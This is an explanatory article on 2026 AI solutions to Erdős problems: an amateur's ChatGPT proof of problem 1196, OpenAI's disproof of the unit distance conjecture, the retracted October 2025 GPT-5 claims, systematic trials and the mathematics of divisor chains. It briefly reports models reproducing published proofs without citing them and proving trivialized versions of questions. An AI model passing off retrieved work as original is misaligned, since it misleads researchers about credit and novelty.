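# The AI mathematics announcements of April and May 2026 and the Leiden Declaration's warning on hype

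## What were the two announcements, and what does a reader need to know first?

In April and May 2026, AI models from OpenAI settled two questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) had left open. An amateur obtained the first solution from ChatGPT, OpenAI's public chatbot. OpenAI itself announced the second, which came from an unreleased model. In June, a group of mathematicians and other scholars published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, whose recommendations to policymakers include the line "Don't believe the hype". Journalists soon linked the Declaration to the two results.

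Liam Price, an amateur, was 23 and had "no advanced mathematics training", according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. On 13 April he gave ChatGPT Erdős problem 1196, a 1960s conjecture about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, and it returned a proof. (The date comes from a reader's comment on the problem's web page, Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*.) On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by nine mathematicians, gives a simplified proof followed by their individual comments.

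Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) discussed the two results together on 29 May. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) followed on 2 June, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, the discipline's world body. That same day, Sloman (2026) opened *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* with the unit distance result. Later in June, Tangermann's *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to "Believe the Hype" About AI*, on the news site Futurism, discussed Price first, then OpenAI, and introduced the Declaration as "perhaps the strongest public rebuke yet".

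Both solutions are correct, though Tangermann described them as claims. In May, Price and seven co-authors, among them Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, published a cleaned-up proof of problem 1196 in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto et al., 2026). The nine mathematicians of the companion paper worked through OpenAI's argument and gave a shorter proof of its theorem. People dispute how much the results matter, who deserves credit for them, how much OpenAI should disclose, and what the results imply about AI outside mathematics. In *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, Hulick (2026) accepted the unit distance result as correct and saw the problem in the discipline's norms for checking proofs, crediting ideas and keeping research open to everyone.

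### Erdős and the problem site

Erdős scattered problems through his papers and letters, and for many of them he offered a cash prize from his own pocket. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that the prizes ranged from a token $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars for problems he thought important or hard, and that a foundation in Iowa has promised to honour the offers since his death. Solvers claimed only a handful of the prizes in the twenty years up to 2017, according to Nautilus' *Cash for Math* (2017).

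Erdős wrote more than 1,000 papers, and for a long time nobody had collected the problems in them. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started putting them on a website, erdosproblems.com, beginning with a couple of hundred and mainly for his own use. Where Erdős had stated a question ambiguously, Bloom worked out the most sensible version. Each problem has a number, a page and a status. Since August 2025 visitors have been able to leave comments, which turned the site into a meeting place for professionals and hobbyists. By 17 October 2026 the database held 1,221 problems, 576 resolved and 645 open, according to Willems in *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

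A long public list of precise, unsolved questions is also a convenient test for AI. Lichtman told Quanta Magazine that AI laboratories came to see the site as effectively a benchmark. It is an odd benchmark because the problems vary so much. Some are obscure remarks that hardly anyone had worked on, and others have occupied specialists for decades, so a report that AI has solved "an Erdős problem" means little unless it identifies the problem. The unit distance conjecture, number 90 on the site, is famous. Bloom put it on a list of his top ten on 16 April, three days after Price's proof. Problem 1196 is less famous, though Lichtman had tried it and got stuck.

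### Conjecture, proof and counterexample

A conjecture is a statement that someone has reason to believe but nobody has proved. A proof derives the statement step by step from accepted axioms, and so covers every case at once. This is necessary because there are usually infinitely many cases. Erdős called a set of whole numbers primitive if no member divides another, as with 2, 5, 9 and 21, and problem 1196 concerns every primitive set whose members are all large. There are infinitely many such sets, so no computer could confirm the conjecture by checking them one at a time, but Price's result is a full proof and covers them all.

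A single counterexample is enough to disprove a general statement. For example, the statement that every odd number above 1 is prime holds for 3, 5 and 7 but fails for 9, so it is false no matter how many other odd numbers are prime. Either a proof or a counterexample would settle the unit distance conjecture. Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and had raised the prize to $500 by 1995, as Bloom recounts in the companion paper.

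No single arrangement of points can refute the unit distance conjecture, because the conjecture concerns what happens as the number of points grows. Let u(n) be the largest number of pairs at distance 1 that n points can have. Erdős conjectured that u(n) is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to 0 as n grows. This means that for any positive ε, however small, u(n) stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. A remarkable arrangement of 1,000 points refutes nothing, since "large enough" might begin at a billion. A refutation has to fix one ε and supply larger and larger arrangements that all have at least n^(1+ε) pairs at distance 1. OpenAI's model found an infinite family of such arrangements.

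### What the growth rates mean

For example, when n is one million, the points form about 500 billion pairs, and the problem is to find how many of those pairs can be exactly 1 unit apart. The values below ignore constant factors, which do not affect a growth rate.

| Number of pairs | Where it comes from | n = 1 million | n = 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n − 1 | Evenly spaced points on a line | 999,999 | 10^30 |
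| about 2n | A plain square grid | 2 million | 2 × 10^30 |
| n^1.014 | The new family, after an improvement by Will Sawin of Princeton | 1.2 million | 2.6 × 10^30 |
| n^(4/3) | The best known upper limit, from 1984 | 100 million | 10^40 |

At a million points, the new family appears to do worse than the plain grid. On these figures, it does better only from around 10^21 points, after which its advantage grows without limit.

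The conjectured n^(1+o(1)) has no row because it has no single value at a million points. It stands for any growth rate whose exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős's own best construction has such a growth rate. He rescaled a square grid so that a very common distance in it became 1, which gives n^(1+C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. If C were 1/2, a value chosen only for illustration, the exponent at a million points would be about 1.19, and the grid would have some 14 million unit distances, far more than n^1.014. But log log n goes to infinity, though very slowly, so the exponent keeps shrinking. With this C, it would drop below 1.014 once n had more than a thousand trillion digits.

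No drawing can show the conjecture failing, because the counterexample is an infinite family of arrangements, and it takes a proof to show that the family has the claimed property at every size. The disproof also doesn't establish how fast u(n) grows. Senger (2026) reports in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that, at the end of May, Sawin's lower bound was n^1.014114, the upper bound was still n^(4/3), and the true growth rate could lie anywhere between them.

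### What a computer check establishes

Mathematicians have traditionally trusted a proof because other mathematicians have read it. Lean, an open-source programming language, can also check proofs. Someone first rewrites the theorem and its proof as code, a process called formalization, and Lean then checks that every step follows from earlier steps and ultimately from the axioms. The check fails if the proof has a gap, even one that a human referee might overlook.

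The guarantee covers only the theorem in the code, which may not be the theorem people had in mind. Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond the Library* that no software can settle whether the two match, because the original statement is in ordinary language and a computer has nothing exact to compare the code with. In February 2026, Tao described how an AI-written Lean proof can turn out to be worthless. The code may use axioms beyond Lean's standard three, or a subtle error in the formal statement may let the proof succeed on a technicality.

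The unit distance result illustrates both points. Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, a company named Logical Intelligence had formalized the argument, but its code assumed one deep theorem of number theory without proving it. Lean had therefore confirmed that the counterexample follows if that theorem holds, which mathematicians have known it does since the 1960s. On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI presented a version that assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. Kevin Buzzard (2026), who helps to maintain Lean's mathematical library, reports in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that he ran that code on his own machine and found proofs of the hard number theory inside it. He also describes how little a person may need to read. In July he spent under five minutes on a shorter file about another problem, leaving the proof to the computer and confirming only that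 the code was harmless, that the statement used only standard definitions and that it was the statement he wanted.

A second Lean theorem has nearly the same name. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, from 11 June, formalizes a one-page argument by L. Alpöge. It proves that for every constant C, there are arbitrarily large n for which some arrangement of n points has more than n^(1+C/log log n) unit distances. This refutes a sharper form of the conjecture, in which C is fixed. But the theorem is compatible with n^(1+o(1)), the conjectured bound that OpenAI's model disproved, because C/log log n tends to 0 for each C. The project's notes describe it as the weaker result. A report that Lean had verified "the disproof of Erdős's conjecture" could therefore refer to either theorem.

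Problem 1196 was simpler to formalize. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reported in May that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate and Price's regular collaborator, had formalized it with software from the start-up Math, Inc. Castelvecchi called such a case rare because so much of mathematics could not yet be formalized in Lean. By Willems's count, 280 of the site's 475 proofs and disproofs had a Lean version by 17 October. A Lean check does not show whether a theorem is new or important.

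### A public chatbot and an unreleased model

Price used the model GPT-5.4 Pro through a ChatGPT Pro subscription that an AI researcher had given him. Anyone who paid for the same subscription could give the model the same problem. Visitors to Bloom's site could also look into how the proof arose, because one of them posted a link to the original conversation. Others read its summary of the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and one asked the model where its main idea came from. The summary left much out, but visitors could continue the conversation.

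OpenAI's result came from a model that nobody outside the company could use. OpenAI published the proof and an abridged chain of thought, and described the model as a general-purpose one that it had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem. Any competent reader can check the proof line by line, but without access to the model, they have to take OpenAI's word for how it was trained and used.

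Before 20 May, most of the news had not come from the stronger private models. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom was surprised that hobbyists and undergraduates using public chatbots had found most of the new solutions to Erdős problems, even though OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several start-ups were giving the problems a lot of attention.

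## Why were AI solutions to Erdős problems disputed before April 2026?

Before Price gave problem 1196 to ChatGPT, OpenAI staff had to retract an announcement about Erdős problems. In October 2025 they said that GPT-5, then the company's latest model, had found solutions to ten of them. All ten solutions were already in published papers, some of them decades old.

### The October 2025 claim

The dispute began with a successful literature search by ChatGPT. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's site when problem 339 struck him as too straightforward to still be open, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* The problem asks whether, if every large enough whole number is a sum of at most r members of a set, a positive fraction of all whole numbers must be sums of exactly r different members. Sawhney gave ChatGPT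 a screenshot of the page, and it pointed him to a published solution. Finding it by hand would have been slow, because Erdős posed the question in a 100-page paper full of other problems, and about 700 later works cite that paper.

Sawhney then joined Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and they had GPT-5 search for a solution to every problem listed as open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that the search found published solutions to ten problems (223, 339, 494, 515, 621, 822, the second part of 883, 903, 1043 and 1079) and notable partial results on ten more.

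Sellke described the finds on social media, and colleagues repeated them less precisely. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted about them on Friday 17 October, and many readers took him to mean that GPT-5 had produced original solutions. Kevin Weil, the company's vice-president for science, went further, writing that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He added that it had made progress on 11 others and that all of them had been "open for decades". Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down* quotes his post in full.

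Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom had not known about. Demis Hassabis, who runs OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, wrote "this is embarrassing". Weil deleted his post and said he had misunderstood Sellke's. Bubeck deleted his the next day and said people had misread it. He later conceded that his posts had caused "a lot of unnecessary confusion". He also pointed out that on 11 October he had described GPT-5 as solving a problem by realizing that someone had solved it 20 years earlier.

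In *Erdosgate*, Marcus did not believe Bubeck's explanation. The Decoder, a technology news site, made the narrower and more defensible complaint that Bubeck chose the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" even though he knew what GPT-5 had contributed. Weil's wording was worse, since "previously unsolved" is false whichever way one reads "found". The searches themselves were sound, and Bloom thought the model's ability to search the literature was "useful and impressive enough" without embellishment.

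### What "open" means on the site

In the same reply, Bloom explained that a problem's open status "only means I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". Bubeck and colleagues take it to mean roughly that at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a published solution and failed to find one. On either reading, a problem listed as open may already have been solved, because searches of the mathematical literature often miss existing solutions.

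Problem 515, for example, asks about the behaviour of certain functions along a path to infinity. A 1984 paper settles it, but the paper proves a more general theorem in different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. Problem 1043 asks whether every region of a certain kind casts a shadow of length at most 2 on some line. A brief remark between two theorems of a 1961 paper shows that the answer is no, but even the standard published review of that paper overlooked it. Most of the proof is in an earlier article in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that Sawhney and Sellke could check it. The site's problem numbers don't help in finding papers this old, because Bloom assigned them decades later.

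Literature search can therefore pass for discovery. In both cases, someone asks an AI about an open problem, gets a correct argument, and sees the problem's status change to solved, perhaps without knowing whether the argument is new. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a question on error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty attempts, it produced an elegant and correct proof of one half of the answer. They were excited until they learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result almost three years earlier, with exactly the same proof of that half. GPT-5 had not mentioned Alon, although a new query later turned up his paper.

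Bloom, Tao and others began to post unsuccessful searches on the site too after October. If several models search for a solution and find none, this is some evidence that the literature does not contain one. Bubeck and colleagues call this a "soft certificate", but it can fail, as it soon did for Barreto.

### The first new solutions

The November paper also reported a new solution, to problem 848. Sawhney and Sellke reached it by combining an idea from GPT-5 with earlier suggestions from three commenters on the site. Because this was a joint effort, it provided little evidence of what a model could do alone.

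At the end of November 2025 Boris Alexeev, who would later present the Lean version of the unit distance disproof, obtained a solution to Problem 124, on sums of powers of whole numbers, from an AI system. Buzzard (2025) said this would be a very rare event if the literature held no earlier solution and the formal statement matched what Erdős had meant. He also noted that the proof was very short. Erdős had asked the question in more than one form, and the AI had proved an easier one that nobody had seriously tried before.

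On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto announced that he and Price had an AI solution to problem 333, but within hours another user found that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper. Their next result, on problem 728, came from GPT-5.2 Pro in the first days of January 2026, and nobody could find an earlier proof. Tao called it a milestone, but with qualifications. He said the AI had worked "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on a first attempt. Erdős's wording needed interpretation, so the AI had answered the problem in the spirit in which the site's community had reconstructed it. The result was new as far as anyone knew, although people had found similar results with similar proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes problem 728 as minor and within reach of known methods. It also reports that problem 397, another success that January, had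 already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils.

By then, Tao had started a public web page that records what AI tools have contributed to each problem. Scientific American reported that by February 2026 AI had helped to reclassify about 100 problems as solved since October, most of them through literature search. In at least two cases, a model had produced an original and valid proof with little human input.

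Totals from this page include more than mathematics done by AI. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, calls the page an observational register of very mixed activity. The extract examined in the survey had formalization entries for 184 problems, and the mathematics in such an entry may be entirely human and decades old. The page also can't be used to calculate a success rate, because people are far more likely to report a solution than the many attempts that failed.

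In January, Tao described a trade-off between how much of the work an AI did and how difficult or novel the solution was. The fully autonomous solutions were short and mostly followed a standard technique, and many were very similar to results already in the literature. Moderately complicated new solutions came from long exchanges in which an AI supplied a key step or calculation. For difficult research papers, people did most of the mathematics and used AI for code, references or pictures. So a mathematician who heard in April that a chatbot had solved an Erdős problem by itself had good reason to expect a short and fairly routine proof.

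### What systematic trials found

These are all successes that somebody chose to announce. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) is more informative because it reports what happened when one system was run over the whole list. A team led by Google DeepMind gave 700 problems marked open on Bloom's site to Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model. Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, checks it and revises it. The AI's own checking cut the 700 problems to 212 candidate solutions, which human experts then judged for correctness and novelty.

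The experts reached a verdict on 200 candidate solutions, all of which had passed the AI check. They found 137 (68.5%) wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but didn't answer the question Erdős had asked, typically because they relied on an interpretation that made it trivial. The remaining 13 (6.5%) answered the question he had asked.

Most of the 13 solutions were not new. The 5 February version counts five as apparently new and eight as already in the literature, after moving problem 935 from one group to the other. Quanta Magazine later counted four as new and nine as old. One of the old solutions, to problem 1089, was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose author had not realized that it answered Erdős's question. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a published argument without citing it, much as GPT-5 had done with Alon's proof.

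*From Solvers to Research* explains why it is wrong to treat 13 out of 700, just under 2%, as the system's success rate. The 13 include both new proofs and retrieved ones, and the 700 are unsolved only according to the site's labels, so nobody knows how many really were. New solutions alone come to about 0.6% or 0.7% of the list. Later trials on other lists gave higher figures.

| Trial | Problems | Outcome | Share |
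|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, January 2026 | 700 marked open | 4 or 5 new solutions | 0.6–0.7% |
| A separate Google DeepMind team, May 2026 | 353 open problems with formal statements | 9 solved autonomously | 2.5% |
| Epoch AI, August to 29 October 2026 | 68 open problems | 17 solved by anyone, with or without AI | 25% |

The models certainly improved over these months, but the last column doesn't measure by how much. DeepMind's May work used only problems already written in formal logic and cost a few hundred dollars per problem. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, chose 68 problems for its benchmark and lists every solution to them, including any that people found unaided. *FrontierMath Erdős*, the benchmark's paper, whose second author is Bloom, concedes that even with a score, experts need time to distinguish a significant new idea from repackaged old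 ones.

Some mathematicians doubted that Erdős problems were the right test. Carlo Pagano, who worked on the Gemini study, told Scientific American that the problems were "not great in some sense" and wanted trials on problems of broader interest. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians launched one alternative, called First Proof. They posed ten questions from their own research whose proofs they had finished but not published, so that a model could not look up the answers. However, an archived copy of one organizer's personal website turned out to contain a partial proof. Checking was also a burden, because the team had to read whatever people sent in, and Lauren Williams of Harvard, another organizer, said that a model offers a confident solution about 90% of the time.

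### Breakthroughs and trivialities

An Erdős problem that has been "open for decades" was posed decades ago, but perhaps nobody was working on it for much of that time. Its age is still partly why a solution sounds impressive. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that most of the problems are isolated, so solving one need not have wider implications, and solutions to the obscure ones often go unnoticed. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said in February that "every individual result has been vastly overhyped by certain corners of the Internet." Scientific American judged that AI had not, by then, produced a proof that would have caused a stir if a person had written it.

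The early AI successes do not show that all Erdős problems are trivial and neglected. Feng and colleagues wrote that the problems they resolved had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". That is fair for the 13 that their system answered, but not for the other 687, because the easiest problems on any list tend to be solved first. The system's failures are only weak evidence that the remaining problems are hard, since a problem that one AI system cannot solve may still be simple. Alon estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems over his career, and he is unlikely to have spent that time on trivial ones.

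Bloom had expected the list to contain both obscure and important problems. When he set up the site, he hoped that modern techniques would solve many of the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" to mark the limits of what mathematicians know. For months, AI had mostly solved obscure problems. His April post "Top 10 Erdős Problems", which included the unit distance conjecture, drew attention back to the important ones.

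## How did an amateur using ChatGPT solve Erdős problem 1196?

Liam Price gave ChatGPT the text of problem 1196 in a single message, and 80 minutes later GPT-5.4 Pro returned a proof. He had not read up on the problem and did not know specialists had spent years on it. "I didn't know what the problem was," he told Scientific American. He sometimes gave Erdős problems to the AI to see what it would come up with.

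Price remembered doing this on an idle Monday afternoon, which fits the date of 13 April. In pr337h4m's Hacker News thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a reader copied the prompt and the line "Thought for 80m 17s" from the shared conversation.

The prompt told the model not to search the internet and described the task as a test of its ability to write "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs". It asked for a full proof or disproof that relied on no unproved assumption, gave the problem, and ended with a reminder that the argument might need creative elements. Apart from the problem itself, its only mathematical content was the label "number theory and primitive sets". The model then took about another 30 minutes to write the solution up as a paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Price wrote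 on the forum that problem 851, by comparison, had taken more than 20 follow-up messages and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of the model's time.

Scientific American wrote only that Price lacked advanced training. Castelvecchi went further in Nature, writing that Price had "no formal training in mathematics" and had not yet attended university. The quoted phrase is too strong if school lessons count as formal training, but both descriptions fit someone who has never studied mathematics at university.

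He did have experience using chatbots to find proofs. He and Kevin Barreto had started in late 2025, at first with the free version of ChatGPT and problems they picked at random. Castelvecchi reports that they routinely fed a proposed solution back into the chatbot, asked it to look for errors, and had it try again until it said the proof looked correct.

Price sent the new proof to Barreto, who realized that it was unusual and alerted specialists. BBC Mundo's *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma* reports that Lichtman learned of it from an unexpected email and, in its headline, that he had worked on the problem for seven years. Price also posted the solution on Bloom's site, where mathematicians analyzed it publicly. The Lean check was still under way when The Decoder first reported the result, but it was complete by the time heise online published *Creative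 solution* later in April. Bloom's page credits "GPT-5.4 Pro (prompted by Price)".

### The theorem

The Erdős sum of a set of whole numbers greater than 1 is the total of 1/(a log a) over all its members a, where log is the natural logarithm. For the primitive set 2, 5, 9 and 21, it is 0.721 + 0.124 + 0.051 + 0.016, or about 0.91. Erdős proved in 1935 that a single bound holds for the sums of all primitive sets, even infinite ones, as Lichtman recounts in *A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture* (2022). That paper proves that the set of all primes has the largest sum, about 1.637.

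Problem 1196 asks how large the Erdős sum of a primitive set can be when the set contains no small numbers. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured in 1966 that if every member of a primitive set is at least x, its Erdős sum is at most 1 + o(1), where the o(1) term tends to 0 as x grows. The theorem that came out of Price's query is a little stronger, because it bounds the sum by 1 + C/log x for some fixed constant C.

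The logarithm grows slowly, so the bound approaches 1 slowly. Nat Sothanaphan, also using GPT, later showed that the excess over 1 is at most γ/log x plus smaller terms, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Without the smaller terms, the bound is about 1.04 for sets of numbers above one million and about 1.0025 for those above 10^100. The best previous bound, which Lichtman had proved, was e^γ × π/4, or about 1.399, no matter how large x was.

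The 1 is the smallest constant that works. The whole numbers with exactly k prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three), show why. For any fixed k they form a primitive set, because multiplying a member by anything greater than 1 adds at least one prime factor. The smallest member is 2^k, so for large k the set contains only large numbers, yet its Erdős sum tends to 1 as k grows. Lichtman had shown this and found that the sum is lowest at k = 6. Padhi (2026), in *Monotonicity of Erdős sums*, proved that the sum rises with each increase in k from there.

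The sum falls short of 1 by roughly 0.0656 × k² / 2^k. At k = 20, where every member is above one million, the shortfall is a few parts in 100,000. The primes above one million have an Erdős sum of only about 0.07. The full set of primes has the largest sum of any primitive set because of its smallest members. Once x is large, the best sets consist of numbers with many prime factors.

### Random chains of divisors

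The proof uses divisibility chains, which are sequences in which each number divides the next, such as 1, 2, 4, 12. A primitive set can contain at most one number from each chain, because the smaller of any two numbers in a chain divides the larger.

This gives a way to bound sums when the chain is random. Suppose a random procedure produces a divisibility chain that contains each number n with probability p(n). For a primitive set A, the sum of p(a) over all a in A is the average number of members of A in the chain. The chain never contains more than one, so the sum is at most 1. If some procedure makes p(n) very close to 1/(n log n), then the Erdős sum of A can hardly exceed 1.

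David Lubell published this kind of argument for a simpler setting in 1966, the year of the conjecture. Suppose you pick up four objects one at a time in random order. After two picks you hold one of six possible pairs, each with probability 1/6. Every other subset of the four objects turns up at some stage with probability at least 1/6. If no subset in a family contains another, you can pass through at most one of them, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 and the family has at most six members.

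For whole numbers, the hard part is choosing the right random steps. The solution uses the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool in the study of prime numbers. Its value Λ(q) is log p if q is a prime p or a power of p, and 0 for every other number. So Λ(2), Λ(4) and Λ(8) all equal log 2, while Λ(6) is 0. The sum of Λ(q) over all the divisors q of a number n is log n. For 12, the divisors 2, 3 and 4 contribute log 2 + log 3 + log 2, which is log 12.

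Dividing each contribution by log n therefore gives probabilities that add up to 1. The random process moves from n down to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n. The possible steps from 12 are as follows.

| Divide 12 by | Λ | Next number | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | log 2 | 6 | 0.279 |
| 3 | log 3 | 4 | 0.442 |
| 4 | log 2 | 3 | 0.279 |
| 6 or 12 | 0 | 2 or 1 | 0 |

The process repeats from the new number until it reaches 1. For instance, from 4 it goes to 2 or straight to 1, each with probability 1/2.

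For the primitive set {4, 6}, a chain that starts at 12 passes through 4 with probability 0.442 and through 6 with probability 0.279. It cannot pass through both, so the total probability of hitting the set is 0.721, which is below 1. The remaining 0.279 is the probability that the chain goes straight from 12 to 3, skipping both members of the set. Jumps like this make the bound slightly loose and caused technical trouble in later applications, but they are harmless for problem 1196.

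### Running the process upwards

A chain that starts at 12 can only bound sums over divisors of 12. To prove a theorem about all primitive sets of large numbers, it is easier to start at 1 and go up. Alexeev and colleagues give a short proof that uses upward chains, which requires a way to reverse the downward steps.

Imagine placing an amount of sand ν(n) on each whole number n, and then letting every number send all its sand down to its divisors with the probabilities above. The reversal works if each n receives from its multiples exactly as much as it had before:

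ν(n) = the sum, over all q > 1, of ν(nq) × Λ(q)/log(nq).

Given such a ν, let the upward chain step from n to nq with probability

[ν(nq)/ν(n)] × Λ(q)/log(nq).

The balance condition ensures that these probabilities add up to 1 for each n.

Now start the chain at 1 and set ν(1) = 1. The chain visits each number n with probability exactly ν(n), and one can prove this by working upwards. Suppose it is true for all the smaller divisors of n. To reach n, the chain must step there from n/q for some q. The probability of visiting n is therefore the sum over q of

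ν(n/q) × [ν(n)/ν(n/q)] × Λ(q)/log n.

The two copies of ν(n/q) cancel. What remains is ν(n) times the sum of Λ(q)/log n, and that sum is 1.

The last ingredient is a formula for ν. For n > 1, one can take

ν(n) = the integral from s = 1 to infinity of log n / (ζ(s) n^s),

where ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ... is the Riemann zeta function. The balance condition follows from a classical identity, which equates the sum of Λ(q)/q^s with −ζ′(s)/ζ(s), and one integration by parts. When n is large, nearly all of the integral comes from values of s just above 1. There 1/ζ(s) is close to s − 1, and the integral works out at about 1/(n log n), just as the argument needs. More precisely, ν(n) is 1/(n log n) multiplied by 1 − 2γ/log n, with an error of order 1/(log n)².

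Let A be a primitive set whose members are all at least x. The upward chain meets A at most once, so the values of ν(a) over A add up to at most 1. Each ν(a) is smaller than 1/(a log a) by a fraction of at most about 2γ/log x. The Erdős sum of A is therefore at most 1 + 2γ/log x plus smaller terms, which proves the theorem.

Another version of the proof shows more directly where the 1 comes from. Each number n sends an amount 1/(n log n) down to its divisors, in the same proportions as before, and receives almost exactly the same amount from its multiples. Take a primitive set A of numbers above x, together with all of their divisors that are at least x. Each member a of A receives about 1/(a log a), all of it from outside this collection, because the collection contains no proper multiple of a. The total inflow is therefore at least about the Erdős sum of A. Nearly all of it must flow out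 again, and it can leave only to numbers below x. Each number n below x receives at most about 1/(n log x) this way. The sum of 1/n over all n below x is about log x, so the total outflow, and therefore the Erdős sum, is at most about 1.

### Why removing the largest prime was not enough

Earlier work on primitive sets also used a divisibility chain, although nobody had described it in those terms. Each step divides by the largest prime factor, with no randomness, so 12 goes to 4, then 2, then 1. Alexeev and colleagues call this the Mertens chain, after Mertens's theorem about products over primes, and trace it to Erdős's 1935 paper.

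This chain can also be run upwards from 1, but it then visits numbers with the wrong probabilities. The probability of visiting n depends on its largest prime factor as well as its size. For example, 1,024, which is 2^10, and the prime 1,021 should both have a probability near 1/(n log n), or about 0.00014. The upward Mertens chain instead visits 1,024 with probability 1/1,024, about seven times the correct value, and 1,021 with about 56% of the correct value.

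The worst case determines the bound on the Erdős sum. Numbers such as 1,021 have about 1/e^γ of the required probability, so this argument can bound the sum only by e^γ, or about 1.781. With the von Mangoldt steps, the probability ν(n) depends only on the size of n, so 1,021 and 1,024 get nearly the same value and the factor e^γ disappears.

More careful estimates could not have improved the old argument's bound of e^γ, because the argument also applies to a wider class of sets, called L-primitive here. A set is L-primitive if you can never get from one member to another by repeatedly removing the largest prime factor. The set {3, 6} is L-primitive even though 3 divides 6, because removing the largest prime factor from 6 leaves 2. The bound e^γ holds for every L-primitive set of large numbers and is the best possible for this class. Getting below it therefore required using more information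 about the numbers than their largest prime factors.

Lichtman explained on the problem's forum that his bound of 1.399 came from studying the second-largest prime factor as well. He had long wanted to do the same for the k largest primes, but that led to an optimization problem over a k-dimensional integral, which looked very complicated. He had periodically asked Noam Brown of OpenAI about it, and more recently Freddie Manners of Google DeepMind, with mixed results for small k. Price didn't know about this plan and just gave the model the problem.

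### Was it a lucky find?

According to one commenter on Bloom's forum who read the summary of the model's chain of thought, the model soon settled on the idea of a random chain with suitable probabilities. About halfway through, it dropped the idea, tried quite different directions and even began to look for counterexamples, then returned to random chains. The von Mangoldt function, the decisive ingredient, does not appear in the summary.

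Tao raised the possibility of "survivor bias", as heise online quotes him. People had run these models thousands of times on Erdős problems and mostly reported the successes, so this run may have just happened to hit on something that worked. He suggested running the model again on the same problem without internet access, ideally after announcing the experiment and promising to publish failures too.

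The firm Arb Research then shared ten further runs of GPT-5.4 Pro with him. Eight produced a claimed proof after 38 to 67 minutes, and the other two produced an assessment that the conjecture was plausible. One of those two had stopped after about two minutes, perhaps because of a fault. Almost all the runs built a random chain, but none featured the von Mangoldt process prominently. Several still reached the inequality that the sum of ν(a) over a primitive set is at most 1.

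The count of eight comes from a quick reading of what the model claimed in each run, and the model was asked not to search the web but not prevented from doing so. Even so, a single stroke of luck is an unlikely explanation. The runs also used different constructions, which makes it less likely that the model copied the published solution. Several approaches using random chains lead to a proof, and GPT-5.4 Pro could apparently find one in most attempts. This is little evidence of its success rate on other problems.

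### What else the method proved

Within three weeks the method had led to several further theorems about primitive sets and divisibility chains, which Alexeev and colleagues included in a paper released in early May as a work in progress. The table lists the main theorems and AI's part in each, according to the paper's disclosure.

| Result | Status before April 2026 | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
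| Problem 1196 | Open | GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof in an autonomous run |
| Problem 1217 | Open | A similar run produced the first proof |
| Erdős primitive set conjecture (problem 164) | Lichtman had proved it | GPT-5.4 Pro assisted with a new, shorter proof |
| Revised Banks–Martin conjecture | Open | An early version of GPT-5.5 Pro assisted |
| Primitive sets of even numbers | Open | GPT-5.4 Pro helped |

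"Autonomous" here means that nobody gave the model mathematical hints after posing the problem.

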